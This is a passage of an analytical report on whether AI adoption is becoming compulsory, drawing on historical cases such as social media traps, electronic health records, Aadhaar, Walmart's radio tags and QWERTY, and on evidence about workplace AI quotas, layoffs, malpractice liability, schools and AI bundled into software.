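The third row shows that TikTok makes its users worse off, whereas a conventional study would stop at the first row and conclude that it makes them better off by $55 a month. A student who needs $55 to leave alone but would pay $24 for everyone to leave loses about 55 + 24 = $79 if she is the only one without TikTok. Her account is worth $55 to her because it spares her that loss, but she would be better off if her campus had never had the app. Non-users gave a roughly similar figure directly. Although they had no account to lose, they would have paid an average of $65 for the TikTok users around them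 to stop.

Users disagreed more than the averages show. The median TikTok user valued the app's presence on campus at −$10, but the median Instagram user valued it at +$10. Instagram's average was below zero because a minority of users strongly disliked having it on campus.

In the second row, about 70% of the students still wanted payment to leave, even with others leaving. In the worked example of a collective trap, by contrast, nobody would start using the product again once everyone had stopped. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students would enjoy being among the few on campus who still had access to what the rest of the world was watching. If so, a one-off agreement to quit would soon break down, and the group would need some way to enforce it.

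Map apps were the control. Nearly every student used one, yet only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, and users valued the apps' existence highly. So the method doesn't produce a negative result for every popular app, and a product can be almost universal without being a trap. On the same survey question, among users, 33% would prefer a world without TikTok and 57% a world without Instagram. Instagram looks like the bigger trap on this question, but TikTok does on the choices with money attached. Those choices concerned one campus for four weeks, while the survey question concerned the whole world permanently. Still, the size of the trap on each platform is uncertain, though its existence is fairly well established.

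The main weakness is that the mass deactivation never took place. The researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, and they acknowledge that their wording may have come close to deceiving people. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of the deactivation going ahead at 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely did not value the app more favourably, which is reassuring. The sample was also self-selected, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Of the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, so the trap probably affects this group too, but a smaller share of it. Some of the researchers have also founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media and would benefit if people believed the result.

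Refusing these apps is hard mostly because people fear missing out. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave this as their main reason for staying. Unlike a hospital tied to its software, these users can open an account elsewhere for free, but a student who would like a gentler app gains little from joining one that her friends don't use. The companies can also increase demand by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that having more platforms would by itself make leaving easier.

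Most chatbots don't connect friends, so they look more like map apps than like Instagram. The experiment offers little guidance on competition for jobs, where other people's use of AI could still hurt non-users.

### Electronic health records

American hospitals could lawfully have kept using paper records, and many might have done so for longer if the government had not made it expensive. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered tens of billions of dollars to hospitals and doctors who adopted certified electronic record systems and used them in prescribed ways. From 2015, those who did not take part received lower reimbursements from the public insurance programmes, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* (2026) reports that 98% of hospitals took part and collected $21.8 billion.

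Researchers disagree about how much of the change the money caused. Julia Adler-Milstein and a colleague compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the payments with 851 that were not, from 2008 to 2015. According to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), yearly adoption rose from 3.2% before the payments to 14.2% after among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1% to 3.3% among ineligible ones. The increase was 7.8 percentage points larger among eligible hospitals, so the payments seem to have raised yearly adoption by about 8 points.

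That subtraction assumes that adoption would have sped up equally in both groups without the payments. But the payments went to acute care hospitals, which treat emergencies and short-term illness, and these may have been about to buy computers anyway. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) estimates a much smaller effect. Among independent hospitals, adoption rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. The paper estimates that without the act it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013. By these estimates, the act brought adoption forward by two years. It cost $48 million for each extra hospital because most of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted anyway.

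The two studies cover different hospitals and periods, and they probably count adoption differently too. Other estimates put adoption in 2008 at only about 10%. The study with the smaller estimate ends before the penalties began. The true effect may well lie between the two estimates. More generally, an official push for a technology that is already spreading will look more effective afterwards than it was.

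The act did not tell hospitals which system to buy, and at first they had plenty to choose from, but that changed within a few years. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) measures the change with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. The index for hospital record systems rose from 1,452 in 2012, about what seven equal firms would produce, to over 2,500 in 2018. Four equal firms would produce 2,500, a level that American regulators have treated as highly concentrated. Over the same period, the share of hospital beds covered by Epic Systems, a private company in Wisconsin, grew from 20.6% to 46.5%. It reached 56.9% by 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*.

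Abulibdeh and colleagues want much tougher regulation of Epic, but they don't attribute its rise to unfair practices alone. Short deadlines favoured a vendor with a record of large installations. Weak certification let poor systems into the market, and hospitals that bought them eventually switched to better ones. Hospitals were also merging, and a merged group usually wants a single system. Network effects then drove further growth. Sites that share a vendor scored 0.68 on one measure of how well they exchange data, against 0.22 for sites with different vendors, so a hospital surrounded by Epic customers has a good reason to choose Epic too. Over 90% of American medical students and residents now train on Epic's systems, which slightly raises the cost of teaching staff to use any other system.

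Moving a large hospital group to a new electronic health record system costs from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion. Partners HealthCare in Boston budgeted $600 million to install Epic and spent $1.2 billion. Abulibdeh and colleagues present this as the cost of leaving Epic, but it is an example of what any hospital group might pay to change vendors.

Some hospitals still leave their vendor. KLAS Research, a firm that interviews hospitals about their software, found that Epic's largest rival, Oracle Health, lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, while Epic gained 77 and lost one customer. Among the Oracle customers KLAS sampled, 30% said the system was not part of their long-term plans. Another 35% said either that they might leave or that they "want to leave but can't". The survey combined those two answers, so it doesn't show how many customers are stuck, but it is evidence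 of both lock-in and its limits. Switching also need not spread a market out, since most of the hospitals that switched were moving to Epic, the largest vendor.

Epic's defenders can reasonably argue that it earned this position on merit, since hospitals choose it after long evaluations and its customers rate it highly. But Texas sued Epic in December 2025, alleging that it monopolised the market (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an antitrust investigation, according to two sources cited in *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026). Neither the lawsuit nor the investigation has yet produced a finding against the company. The European Union has adopted rules that will require vendors to prove their systems can exchange data before selling them, but these take effect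 between 2027 and 2030, so it is too early to say whether they will prevent the same outcome.

### Did compulsory records become safer records?

Electronic health records are unusually good for studying safety because American hospitals can take a standard test of whether their system catches dangerous drug orders. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed 8,657 yearly results. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. About a decade after the act, when nearly every hospital had adopted electronic records, the average system still failed about a third of the test. Scores varied widely between vendors, so careful buyers could compare systems on safety.

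They also varied widely between hospitals. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (2026) examined a drug-safety database that many hospitals plug into their record systems. With every feature switched on, the product scored 94% on the same test, far above the national average for hospitals in 2018. Hospitals decide which warnings to switch on, and doctors who see too many tend to ignore them. A hospital could therefore buy the safest product and still run it unsafely. Buyers comparing AI systems face the same difficulty, because testing a system as sold may reveal little about how safe it will be once installed.

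The certification rules worked less well as a minimum standard. Vendors had to pass an independent test before their customers could claim the payments. eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented what its software could do, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. The software was supposed to look up any drug code in a complete database, but the government alleged that the company had typed in only the 16 codes it knew the testers would use, according to HealthExec's *eClinicalWorks to pay $155M to settle claims it faked certification*. This crude form of proxy compliance would work just as well on any AI safety test whose questions the vendor knows beforehand.

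Hospitals could also satisfy the act without using the systems well, because it rewarded processes such as collecting certain data and counting secure messages. Some critics called it a "check the box" programme. The act also left vendors with weak reasons to prevent harm. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that Epic's contracts contain clauses that protect it from responsibility when faulty software injures a patient. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor in that position does too little safety work, although nobody has measured how much these clauses matter.

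The doctors and nurses who use electronic health record systems had the least say in choosing them. Public health authorities in Denmark, Finland and Norway bought Epic for whole regions. In Finland, fewer than 10% of clinicians agreed that it had improved the quality of care, and health authorities in Norway warned that it endangered patients. Large projects like these often go badly whichever vendor is chosen, so these cases are weak evidence against Epic in particular.

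### India's identity number

In 2010 India began issuing Aadhaar numbers, twelve-digit identifiers linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government presented enrolment as voluntary, but ministries soon began asking for the number before paying benefits. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking one. Parliament passed an act in 2016 that let the government require the number from people claiming subsidies, and in 2017 new rules required it for tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones.

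In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar identity system by four votes to one, with limits. The government could go on requiring Aadhaar for welfare payments and income tax. The court struck down the rules requiring it for bank accounts and phones, stopped private companies from relying on the Aadhaar Act to demand the number, and ruled that schools could not make it a condition of admission. By then more than a billion people had enrolled. A year later Parliament changed the law so that banks and phone companies could accept Aadhaar from customers who offered it voluntarily.

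A series of official decisions made Aadhaar hard to refuse, and network effects played little part. A court could therefore cancel some of the requirements in a single ruling, whereas no court could cancel the fear of missing out that makes Instagram hard to refuse. But the ruling came late, and even then only people who could manage without subsidies and didn't file tax returns could avoid Aadhaar. Poor households had the least freedom to refuse because they depend most on rations and pensions.

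People who depend on Aadhaar have almost no chance to choose a safer supplier, because the state is the only one. A labourer whose worn fingerprints the scanner can't read can't switch to a rival scheme, and can only complain to officials or go to court. In Hirschman's terms, people have voice but no exit. Using their voice achieved something in this case, but it took years of litigation.

### Walmart's radio tags

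In June 2003 Walmart told its 100 largest suppliers to put radio tags on the pallets and cases they sent it, starting in January 2005. Scanners can read these tags even when they are out of sight, so Walmart hoped to track stock without counting boxes by hand. Few suppliers could do without Walmart as a customer, and many observers expected the rest of the industry to follow.

Walmart required suppliers to put radio tags on their goods, but the tags were expensive relative to cheap goods, and metal and liquids interfered with the signal. Suppliers paid for the tags, while Walmart expected to get much of the saving. Many suppliers did the minimum, tagging a few goods just before shipping and learning nothing from the data. In 2008 Sam's Club, Walmart's warehouse chain, announced charges for untagged pallets, then reduced them sharply. The programme faded soon afterwards.

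Walmart's demand failed because suppliers never had much to lose by refusing. Walmart needed its biggest suppliers' brands and was not prepared to drop them over a tag. A company that tells its staff to use AI may be in a similar position if its best people would rather leave, or if they open the tool once a week just to be counted as users. As tags became cheaper and more reliable, Walmart later tried again, requiring them on individual items of clothing and, from 2022, on other goods such as homeware. This second attempt did much better because the tags now helped shops track what was on the shelf. Several makers produced tags to a common industry standard, so suppliers who complied were not tied to one maker.

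### The typewriter keyboard

Economists often cite the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a market stuck with an inferior product. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

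Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's study was badly designed and saw signs that Dvorak himself had been involved in it. A 1956 government experiment had a different result. Typists who switched to Dvorak's layout took about 25 days of training to regain their old speed, and then improved less than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that Dvorak's layout was at best slightly better than QWERTY.

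They also noticed that the ten-day figure undermines the story it is meant to support. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer with a hundred typists could have retrained them and profited within the month, even if nobody else changed layout. A switching cost that small should not hold anyone for decades. David could answer that typists change jobs and want a skill they can use elsewhere, but a ten-day payback would still have been worthwhile for an employer who kept them for a year.

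Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger case in this dispute, but their result is narrower than people sometimes suppose. It removes the most famous example of a market locked into a much worse product, without proving that no such market exists. The keyboard also tied typists to a standard but left them free to choose a supplier. Those who could use only QWERTY could still buy from whichever manufacturer offered lighter keys or a better guarantee.

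### What the cases support together

In each case where a technology became hard to refuse, the people and institutions that refused it lost something they could not easily replace, whether friends' company, hospital income or a food ration. Walmart could have imposed such a loss and chose not to. So an organisation's willingness to cut ties with those who refuse is a better guide than its size to whether its demand for AI use will succeed.

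Becoming compulsory did not, by itself, tie people to one supplier. Keyboards came from many makers and Aadhaar from one, for other reasons. Electronic health records give more cause for concern about the AI market. Three years after the HITECH Act, hospitals could choose among several vendors in a competitive market, much as firms buying AI can now. Six years later, that market was highly concentrated. The AI market could also become concentrated, but not necessarily, because most AI users lack hospitals' networks of shared records and billion-dollar installations.

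There is little evidence that users' choices made products safer. Hospitals had a test, a range of scores and strong reasons to care about drug errors, but progress was still slow. Hospitals that left Oracle Health seem to have done so mostly because of general dissatisfaction and doubts about its future. None of the cases clearly shows large numbers of customers abandoning an unsafe product because a safer one was available.

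Famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose employers or governments push 100 technologies on people, and 10 become compulsory while 90 are abandoned. If historians write about 8 of the 10 but only 4 of the 90, two-thirds of the recorded cases will have ended in compulsion, although the true rate was one in ten. Walmart's tags are well known partly because Walmart is, and many smaller mandates have surely failed without anyone studying them.

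Another bias, in which cases get studied, makes compulsion look worse than it usually is. Economists studied Instagram because people complained about it, and QWERTY became a textbook example because it seemed to be a mistake. Technologies that became almost universal and that people are happy with, like the map apps, get much less attention. Together the cases show how a technology can become compulsory and how a market can then become closed to alternatives, but they don't show how likely either is with AI.

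## Is AI use already compulsory?

Most American workers can still ignore AI and keep their jobs. Programmers at some technology companies have to use it, or at least appear to, and malpractice law may one day require doctors to use it even if their employers don't. The most detailed evidence comes from a Chinese company that set its staff a monthly quota for AI use, threatened to fine those who missed it, and logged every query.

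### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical device maker with about 9,000 workers. On 1 March 2025 the firm gave its roughly 5,000 non-production workers access to an AI assistant. It had built the assistant on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and trained it further on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by manual search. Even so, only 14.8% of the staff tried it in the first month.

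On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all staff to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and anyone who kept missing it would be fined RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of April 46% of staff had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The order reached every branch on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and some staff would surely have tried the assistant anyway.

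After three months under the quota, about four in ten staff had never sent a query. The fine may have been too small. If a throwaway query takes a minute, 200 of them take three hours and twenty minutes, and 2% of a 170-hour working month is three hours and twenty-four minutes. Someone who expected nothing useful from the assistant would therefore lose about as much by complying as by paying the fine.

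Most people who did comply stopped at or just above the minimum. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Use was also heaviest at the end of the month, when each of the last few days accounted for 7% or 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for an ordinary working day early in the month. Gong and colleagues had a language model sort the queries by content, and checked its classifications against those of three human readers on a sample of 1,000. They found that 31% of queries either repeated word for word one that the same employee had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

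Branches complained that the quota took too much time, and in July headquarters halved it to 100. Headquarters announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and branches disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Nineteen switched to the lower target at once, eight switched later in the year, and fifteen kept enforcing 200 until December.

This muddle let the researchers compare how employees' behaviour changed in branches that had switched with how it changed, over the same months, in branches still at 200. Anything that affected the whole firm, such as a seasonal lull in sales, would affect both groups and cancel out. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Before the switch, they had similar staff and AI use and showed no sign of diverging.

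Halving the target cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. About 26 of those were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries fell by about three a month, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. Queries scored as most relevant to the employee's job rose by 11 or 12 a month.

Monthly sales also rose by 7% among the 500 or so salespeople whose results the researchers could see. An employee who went from 200 throwaway queries to 100 would save about an hour and forty minutes a month, or 1% of working time, which seems too little to explain the increase. Gong and colleagues suggest that the old quota also caused a rush at the end of the month that left less time for selling, which could be right if deals tend to close then. But these salespeople worked in only eight branches, and the increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 14%,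 so the finding about wasted queries is much more secure than the finding about sales.

The study measures the effect of relaxing a quota, not of imposing one. It also shows an employer deciding both whether employees had to use AI and which system they had to use. Only queries to the firm's own assistant counted, so an employee who preferred another chatbot, or thought another one safer with customer records, would still have had to send 200 queries to the firm's. The firm, not its employees, chose the model the assistant ran on.

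### How many workers have to use AI?

Gallup, the American polling company, regularly asks a random sample of US employees how often they use AI in their jobs:

| 2026 | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The first row comes from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026), the second from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026), and the third from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Use is growing steadily, but 47% of employees still use AI once a year or less, so many people can evidently hold a job while rarely or never using it. Use also varies widely by industry. In August, 44% of technology workers used AI every day, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17%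 in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

These figures measure use, which is only loosely related to compulsion. People may use AI every day because they like it, or avoid it and risk losing a promotion. They may also underreport their use without realizing it. A nurse whose records system uses AI to rank patients by risk could honestly answer that she never uses AI.

Survey data offer some hints about whether orders from above drive the growth in AI use. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) followed more than 30,000 employees in Gallup's panel from 2023 to early 2026. Makridis also works for Gallup. Senior leaders were the heaviest users, with a little over 40% using AI several times a week, compared with a little over 20% of staff who manage nobody. If bosses were mainly forcing AI on reluctant subordinates, one would expect the subordinates to use it more. The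 comparison isn't decisive, because leaders also do more of the writing and planning that AI helps with. However, employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, even after Makridis adjusted for individual differences. Employees may feel considerable pressure from a strategy that doesn't order them to use AI, but enthusiastic users may also be quicker to notice that their organisation has a strategy.

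Surveys that ask directly about requirements are weaker than Gallup's. In the third quarter of 2026, SurveyMonkey (2026), working with the broadcaster CNBC, found that 6% of workers were at companies that require AI, 5% at companies that ban it and 34% at companies that leave it optional, while 55% said their employer had no official policy. SurveyMonkey's summary gives no sample size, and its respondents seem unusually keen on AI, since 29% used it daily. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,078 people and also found that 6% were required to use AI, while 2% were barred from using it. Its respondents weren't typical either, since they were on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and 89% had used AI for work.

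Two samples that lean towards heavy AI users probably overstate how many employers require AI use. The true share of workers formally required to use it is therefore likely to be 6% or lower, although 6% of American workers would still be about ten million people.

The figure is much higher when the question is looser. Omni Calculator (2026), a website that publishes online calculators, surveyed 918 employed adults, and 22% said their employer provided official AI tools that they were *expected* to use. This is one survey from a company not known for polling. But most compulsion in practice would come from expectations that fall short of a formal requirement, because an employer rarely needs a written rule if everyone knows what the manager wants. In the same survey, 26% admitted to avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team, so many of those expectations evidently go unenforced.

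Some employers do enforce AI requirements. Remote, a company that sells human resources software, made all of its roughly 2,000 staff take a five-hour AI course on paid time. In *$3 billion Remote CEO made employee to take a five-hour AI course* (Royle, 2026), its chief executive said that anyone who skipped the course would not be rated as meeting expectations in their performance review, and added, "So everybody did it." Other workplaces go further and set staff a minimum number of tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models process) or a minimum time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

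### Do people lose their jobs for not using AI?

*U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that, among unemployed Americans who said they were out of work because of a layoff, 62% had used AI once a year or less in their last job. This much-repeated statistic seems to suggest that workers who rarely use AI are more likely to be laid off.

The 62% figure proves little by itself, because half of the people who still had jobs were non-users too. If layoffs were unrelated to AI use, about 50% of the laid-off would be non-users. The gap between 62% and 50% implies that non-users were about 1.6 times as likely as users to be in the laid-off group.

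That gap is probably not a fluke. James and Pendell report that it holds after allowing for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff. The gap was wider in technology, where the predicted chance of being laid off was about 6% for workers who used AI at least monthly and 18% for those who used it less, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026). But only 13% of the 660 laid-off people in the survey had worked in technology, so the comparison includes only about 85 laid-off technology workers.

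Another problem is that Gallup asked people who were unemployed at the time, which leaves out anyone who lost a job and had already found another. If AI users and non-users lost their jobs at the same rate, but non-users took 1.6 times as long to find new ones, a snapshot of the unemployed would show the same gap, and "three times more likely to be laid off" would be wrong. Finding work more slowly would still be a disadvantage of not using AI if AI skills were the reason, but they may not be. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, notes that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already, and people in good jobs tend to be safer for many reasons.

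Only 1% of the laid-off people named AI or automation as the main cause. Someone replaced by software would give that answer, but someone dismissed for not using AI would more likely have been told the reason was "restructuring". So these data are compatible with some dismissals for not using AI, especially in technology, but they don't measure how many there were.

### Employers who stepped back

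Several companies that pushed AI hardest scaled back that push in 2026. Amazon had an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by how much AI they used. Employees ran the company's tool on trivial tasks to climb it, according to a Financial Times report described by Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reports that Amazon scrapped the leaderboard after this practice, known as "tokenmaxxing", drove up its computing costs. Uber used up its entire 2026 budget for AI coding by April and capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per tool, and Walmart limited the use of its in-house AI agent.

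An employer can cap AI use and still require a minimum. Uber's cap stops a programmer from spending $2,000 a month on a coding tool, but it doesn't entitle her to spend nothing. Amazon's AI metrics still count even without the leaderboard, according to Tilo (2026), *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. The engineering budget at Databricks, a data company, remained unlimited.

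Pressure to use AI doesn't always come from management. The best-known leaderboard at Meta, which gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend", was one employee's own project, according to Munis (2026). Deleting such a page would not by itself end the competition among colleagues that made it popular.

Staff at Proton, a Swiss company known for private email, limited what management could demand. In October 2026 Proton told employees that it would interview some of them again about how they used AI, with their jobs possibly at stake. After the news site 404 Media reported on the plan, the chief executive, Andy Yen, cancelled the interviews but said he would keep pushing AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Proton CEO Cancels Staff AI Re-Interviews, 404 Media Says* (2026). According to the earlier reporting, an employee had asked for a few days of penetration testing, in which specialists try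 to break into a system, before new code went live. Yen told the company's security channel to "stop lovingly handcrafting all our code and use AI more". Proton could still follow that instruction with the safest AI model on the market, but there would be less time to check what the model had written.

Employees who comply with a requirement to use AI may also lose their supervisors' trust. In experiments published in *The Leadership Quarterly*, Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and colleagues told supervisors whether an employee had used AI for a report, then asked whether they would trust the report, not how good it was. Employees had a 68% chance of being trusted if they hadn't used AI and a 24% chance if they had, according to *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026). An earlier set of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people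 also found that trust fell when someone disclosed using AI (Eller College of Management, *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*).

The fall from 68% to 24% would probably be smaller outside the laboratory, where supervisors also see whether the work is good. The distrust may have some basis, though. Founder Reports (2026) found that 45% of workers had fixed or redone a colleague's work because it relied too heavily on AI. Among workers at companies that require AI, the figure was 73%.

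A worker can face both pressures at once, from an employer that counts tokens and a supervisor who distrusts AI. It then makes sense to run up tokens on trivial tasks, as people did at Amazon, and to keep quiet about using AI for important work. That makes it harder for the employer to find out which tasks involve AI, or whether staff are putting customer data into an unvetted assistant. If AI use becomes normal enough, the loss of trust may fade, which would weaken one of the things slowing adoption.

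### When refusing becomes negligence

A doctor or engineer who works without AI can be sued, even if no boss requires them to use it. American lawyers often trace this kind of pressure to a shipping case. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after hearing the weather service's storm warning by radio, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers.

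In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for a storm loss because its tugs lacked radios, although no law required them and only one towing company routinely supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it would have prevented the loss. Tug owners could still sail without radios after the ruling, but they would have to pay for storm losses that a radio could have prevented.

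Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), two law professors and a computer scientist, applied similar reasoning to medicine in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In some field, a machine becomes better than human doctors at diagnosis.
2. Malpractice law asks whether a doctor met the standard of care. Once the machine's superiority is well established, ignoring it starts to fall below that standard.
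3. Hospitals and their insurers, who pay for mistakes, therefore insist on the machine.
4. If doctors who overrule the machine are wrong more often than right, paying a doctor to check it looks wasteful, and hospitals leave the diagnosis to the machine alone.
5. Fewer doctors then practise diagnosis, so fewer can notice when the machine goes wrong or supply fresh human judgements to train its successors.

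They propose changing the law before this happens, so that the standard of care requires doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

The second step is less automatic than the tug case suggests. Courts have usually let doctors set their own standard, so a doctor who does what other competent doctors do is generally safe from liability. The famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a Washington State court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Few courts elsewhere followed it. If custom remains the standard, malpractice law will push doctors to use AI only once most of their colleagues do. A radiologist who refuses to use AI is legally safe when a tenth of radiologists use it, but at risk when nine-tenths do. This resembles the tipping point in the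 example of a collective trap, except that the holdouts would face lawsuits rather than lost customers. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars whose summaries of the law carry weight in court, approved a text that relies less on custom, which could make the pressure start sooner.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read a version that didn't mention AI. Others read that an AI system had also missed the abnormality, or that the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

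In the brain bleed case, about 56% of jurors sided against the radiologist when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had spotted it. The figures for lung cancer were about 65%, 64% and 79%. The differences between having no AI and having an AI that agreed with the radiologist could easily be chance, but the increase when the radiologist overruled a correct AI could not. Fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

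The experiment had no version in which the radiologist could have used AI and declined, which is the situation that Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry about. It does show that a doctor who has already adopted AI takes a risk by overruling it. On these figures, a radiologist who misses a bleed is more likely to be blamed if she had AI than if she didn't, provided that the AI caught the bleed and she overruled it in more than about a quarter of such cases. (With 27 in 100, for instance, the average chance that a juror blames her is 0.27 × 73 + 0.73 × 50, or about 56%, the same as with no AI.) A good AI would also save her from missing some bleeds, and that may matter more. But a cautious radiologist could reasonably conclude that today's jurors are less likely to blame her for a missed bleed if she had no AI than if she overruled one.

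Compulsion through liability has one advantage over a query quota. In principle it applies only to AI that works, because a court asks whether the device would have prevented the harm, and a hospital that installed a poor system could be liable for that instead. The same reasoning might in time penalise a hospital for keeping a system long after a clearly safer one came out. That is speculation, because courts haven't yet built up a body of rulings that doctors must use AI.

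### Schools

South Korea tried to require AI in every classroom but retreated within months. The education ministry planned to introduce digital textbooks that adapted to each pupil, starting in March 2025 with mathematics, English and computing in certain years. Because these were official textbooks, any school would have found them hard to avoid. Parents worried about screen time and teachers complained of poor preparation, and in January 2025 the ministry made the first year voluntary. About a third of schools adopted the textbooks.

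In August 2025, two months after a new president took office, the National Assembly reclassified the textbooks as supplementary material. Schools could still use them, but the curriculum no longer depended on them, and the number of schools using them fell by about half. Publishers that had spent heavily on development protested. The software had not become worse between June and September, so a great many schools had evidently used the textbooks because of their earlier status.

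American school districts have been restricting AI use rather than requiring it. In September 2026, the largest district, New York City, announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and the second largest, Los Angeles, announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

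A pupil who writes her own essays while her classmates polish theirs with a chatbot may get lower marks, and her parents can't fix that by keeping her off it. A district-wide ban of this sort removes the disadvantage if schools can enforce it. That will be much easier for essays written in class than for homework, where teachers can't reliably tell who used a chatbot. A district that wants pupils to be able to avoid AI without losing marks probably has to change how it assesses them, as well as what they may open on a school laptop.

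Universities face less pressure to ban AI and more to require it. Ohio State University announced in 2025 that all its undergraduates, beginning with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI in their own field. Students who object to AI on principle can still choose another university, but those who want to attend Ohio State now have to accept the requirement or contest it.

### AI that comes with the software

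Many people use AI because companies added it to products they already depended on. When Google put AI-written summaries above its American search results in 2024, it offered no setting to turn them off, although a "Web" filter showed only ordinary links. In 2025, WhatsApp added a button for Meta's assistant in Europe that users couldn't remove. The company called it optional, which was true in the narrow sense that nobody had to press it.

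Whether Google's AI search summaries count as compulsory depends on how hard they are to avoid. Scrolling past one takes a second, so they aren't compulsory by the definition used here. They can still change behaviour, because some people who would never have opened a chatbot will read the summary and stop there. Readers also can't pick a safer system for the summaries without changing search engine, since Google chooses the model.

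In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Australian household versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. It raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. It told subscribers they could pay the new price or cancel. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national consumer regulator, sued in October 2025. It alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not mentioning a third choice, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, which subscribers saw only if they began to cancel.

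In November 2025 Microsoft apologised, emailed subscribers about the Classic plan and offered refunds to those who moved to it. This fixed the immediate problem for people who read the email. The regulator's case was about what Microsoft told its customers, and it did not argue that a company must always sell its software without AI. If Microsoft had never offered a Classic plan, the regulator would have had no hidden option to complain about, and a household that wanted to keep Word would have had to pay A$50 more a year for an assistant it might never use.

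Those subscribers had to pay the extra A$50 or move to a rival office program, and many families would pay rather than move their files and change their habits. A company whose product is hard to leave can therefore spread AI to millions of customers who never asked for it, and adoption figures that count subscriptions will include them all.

### Rights to refuse

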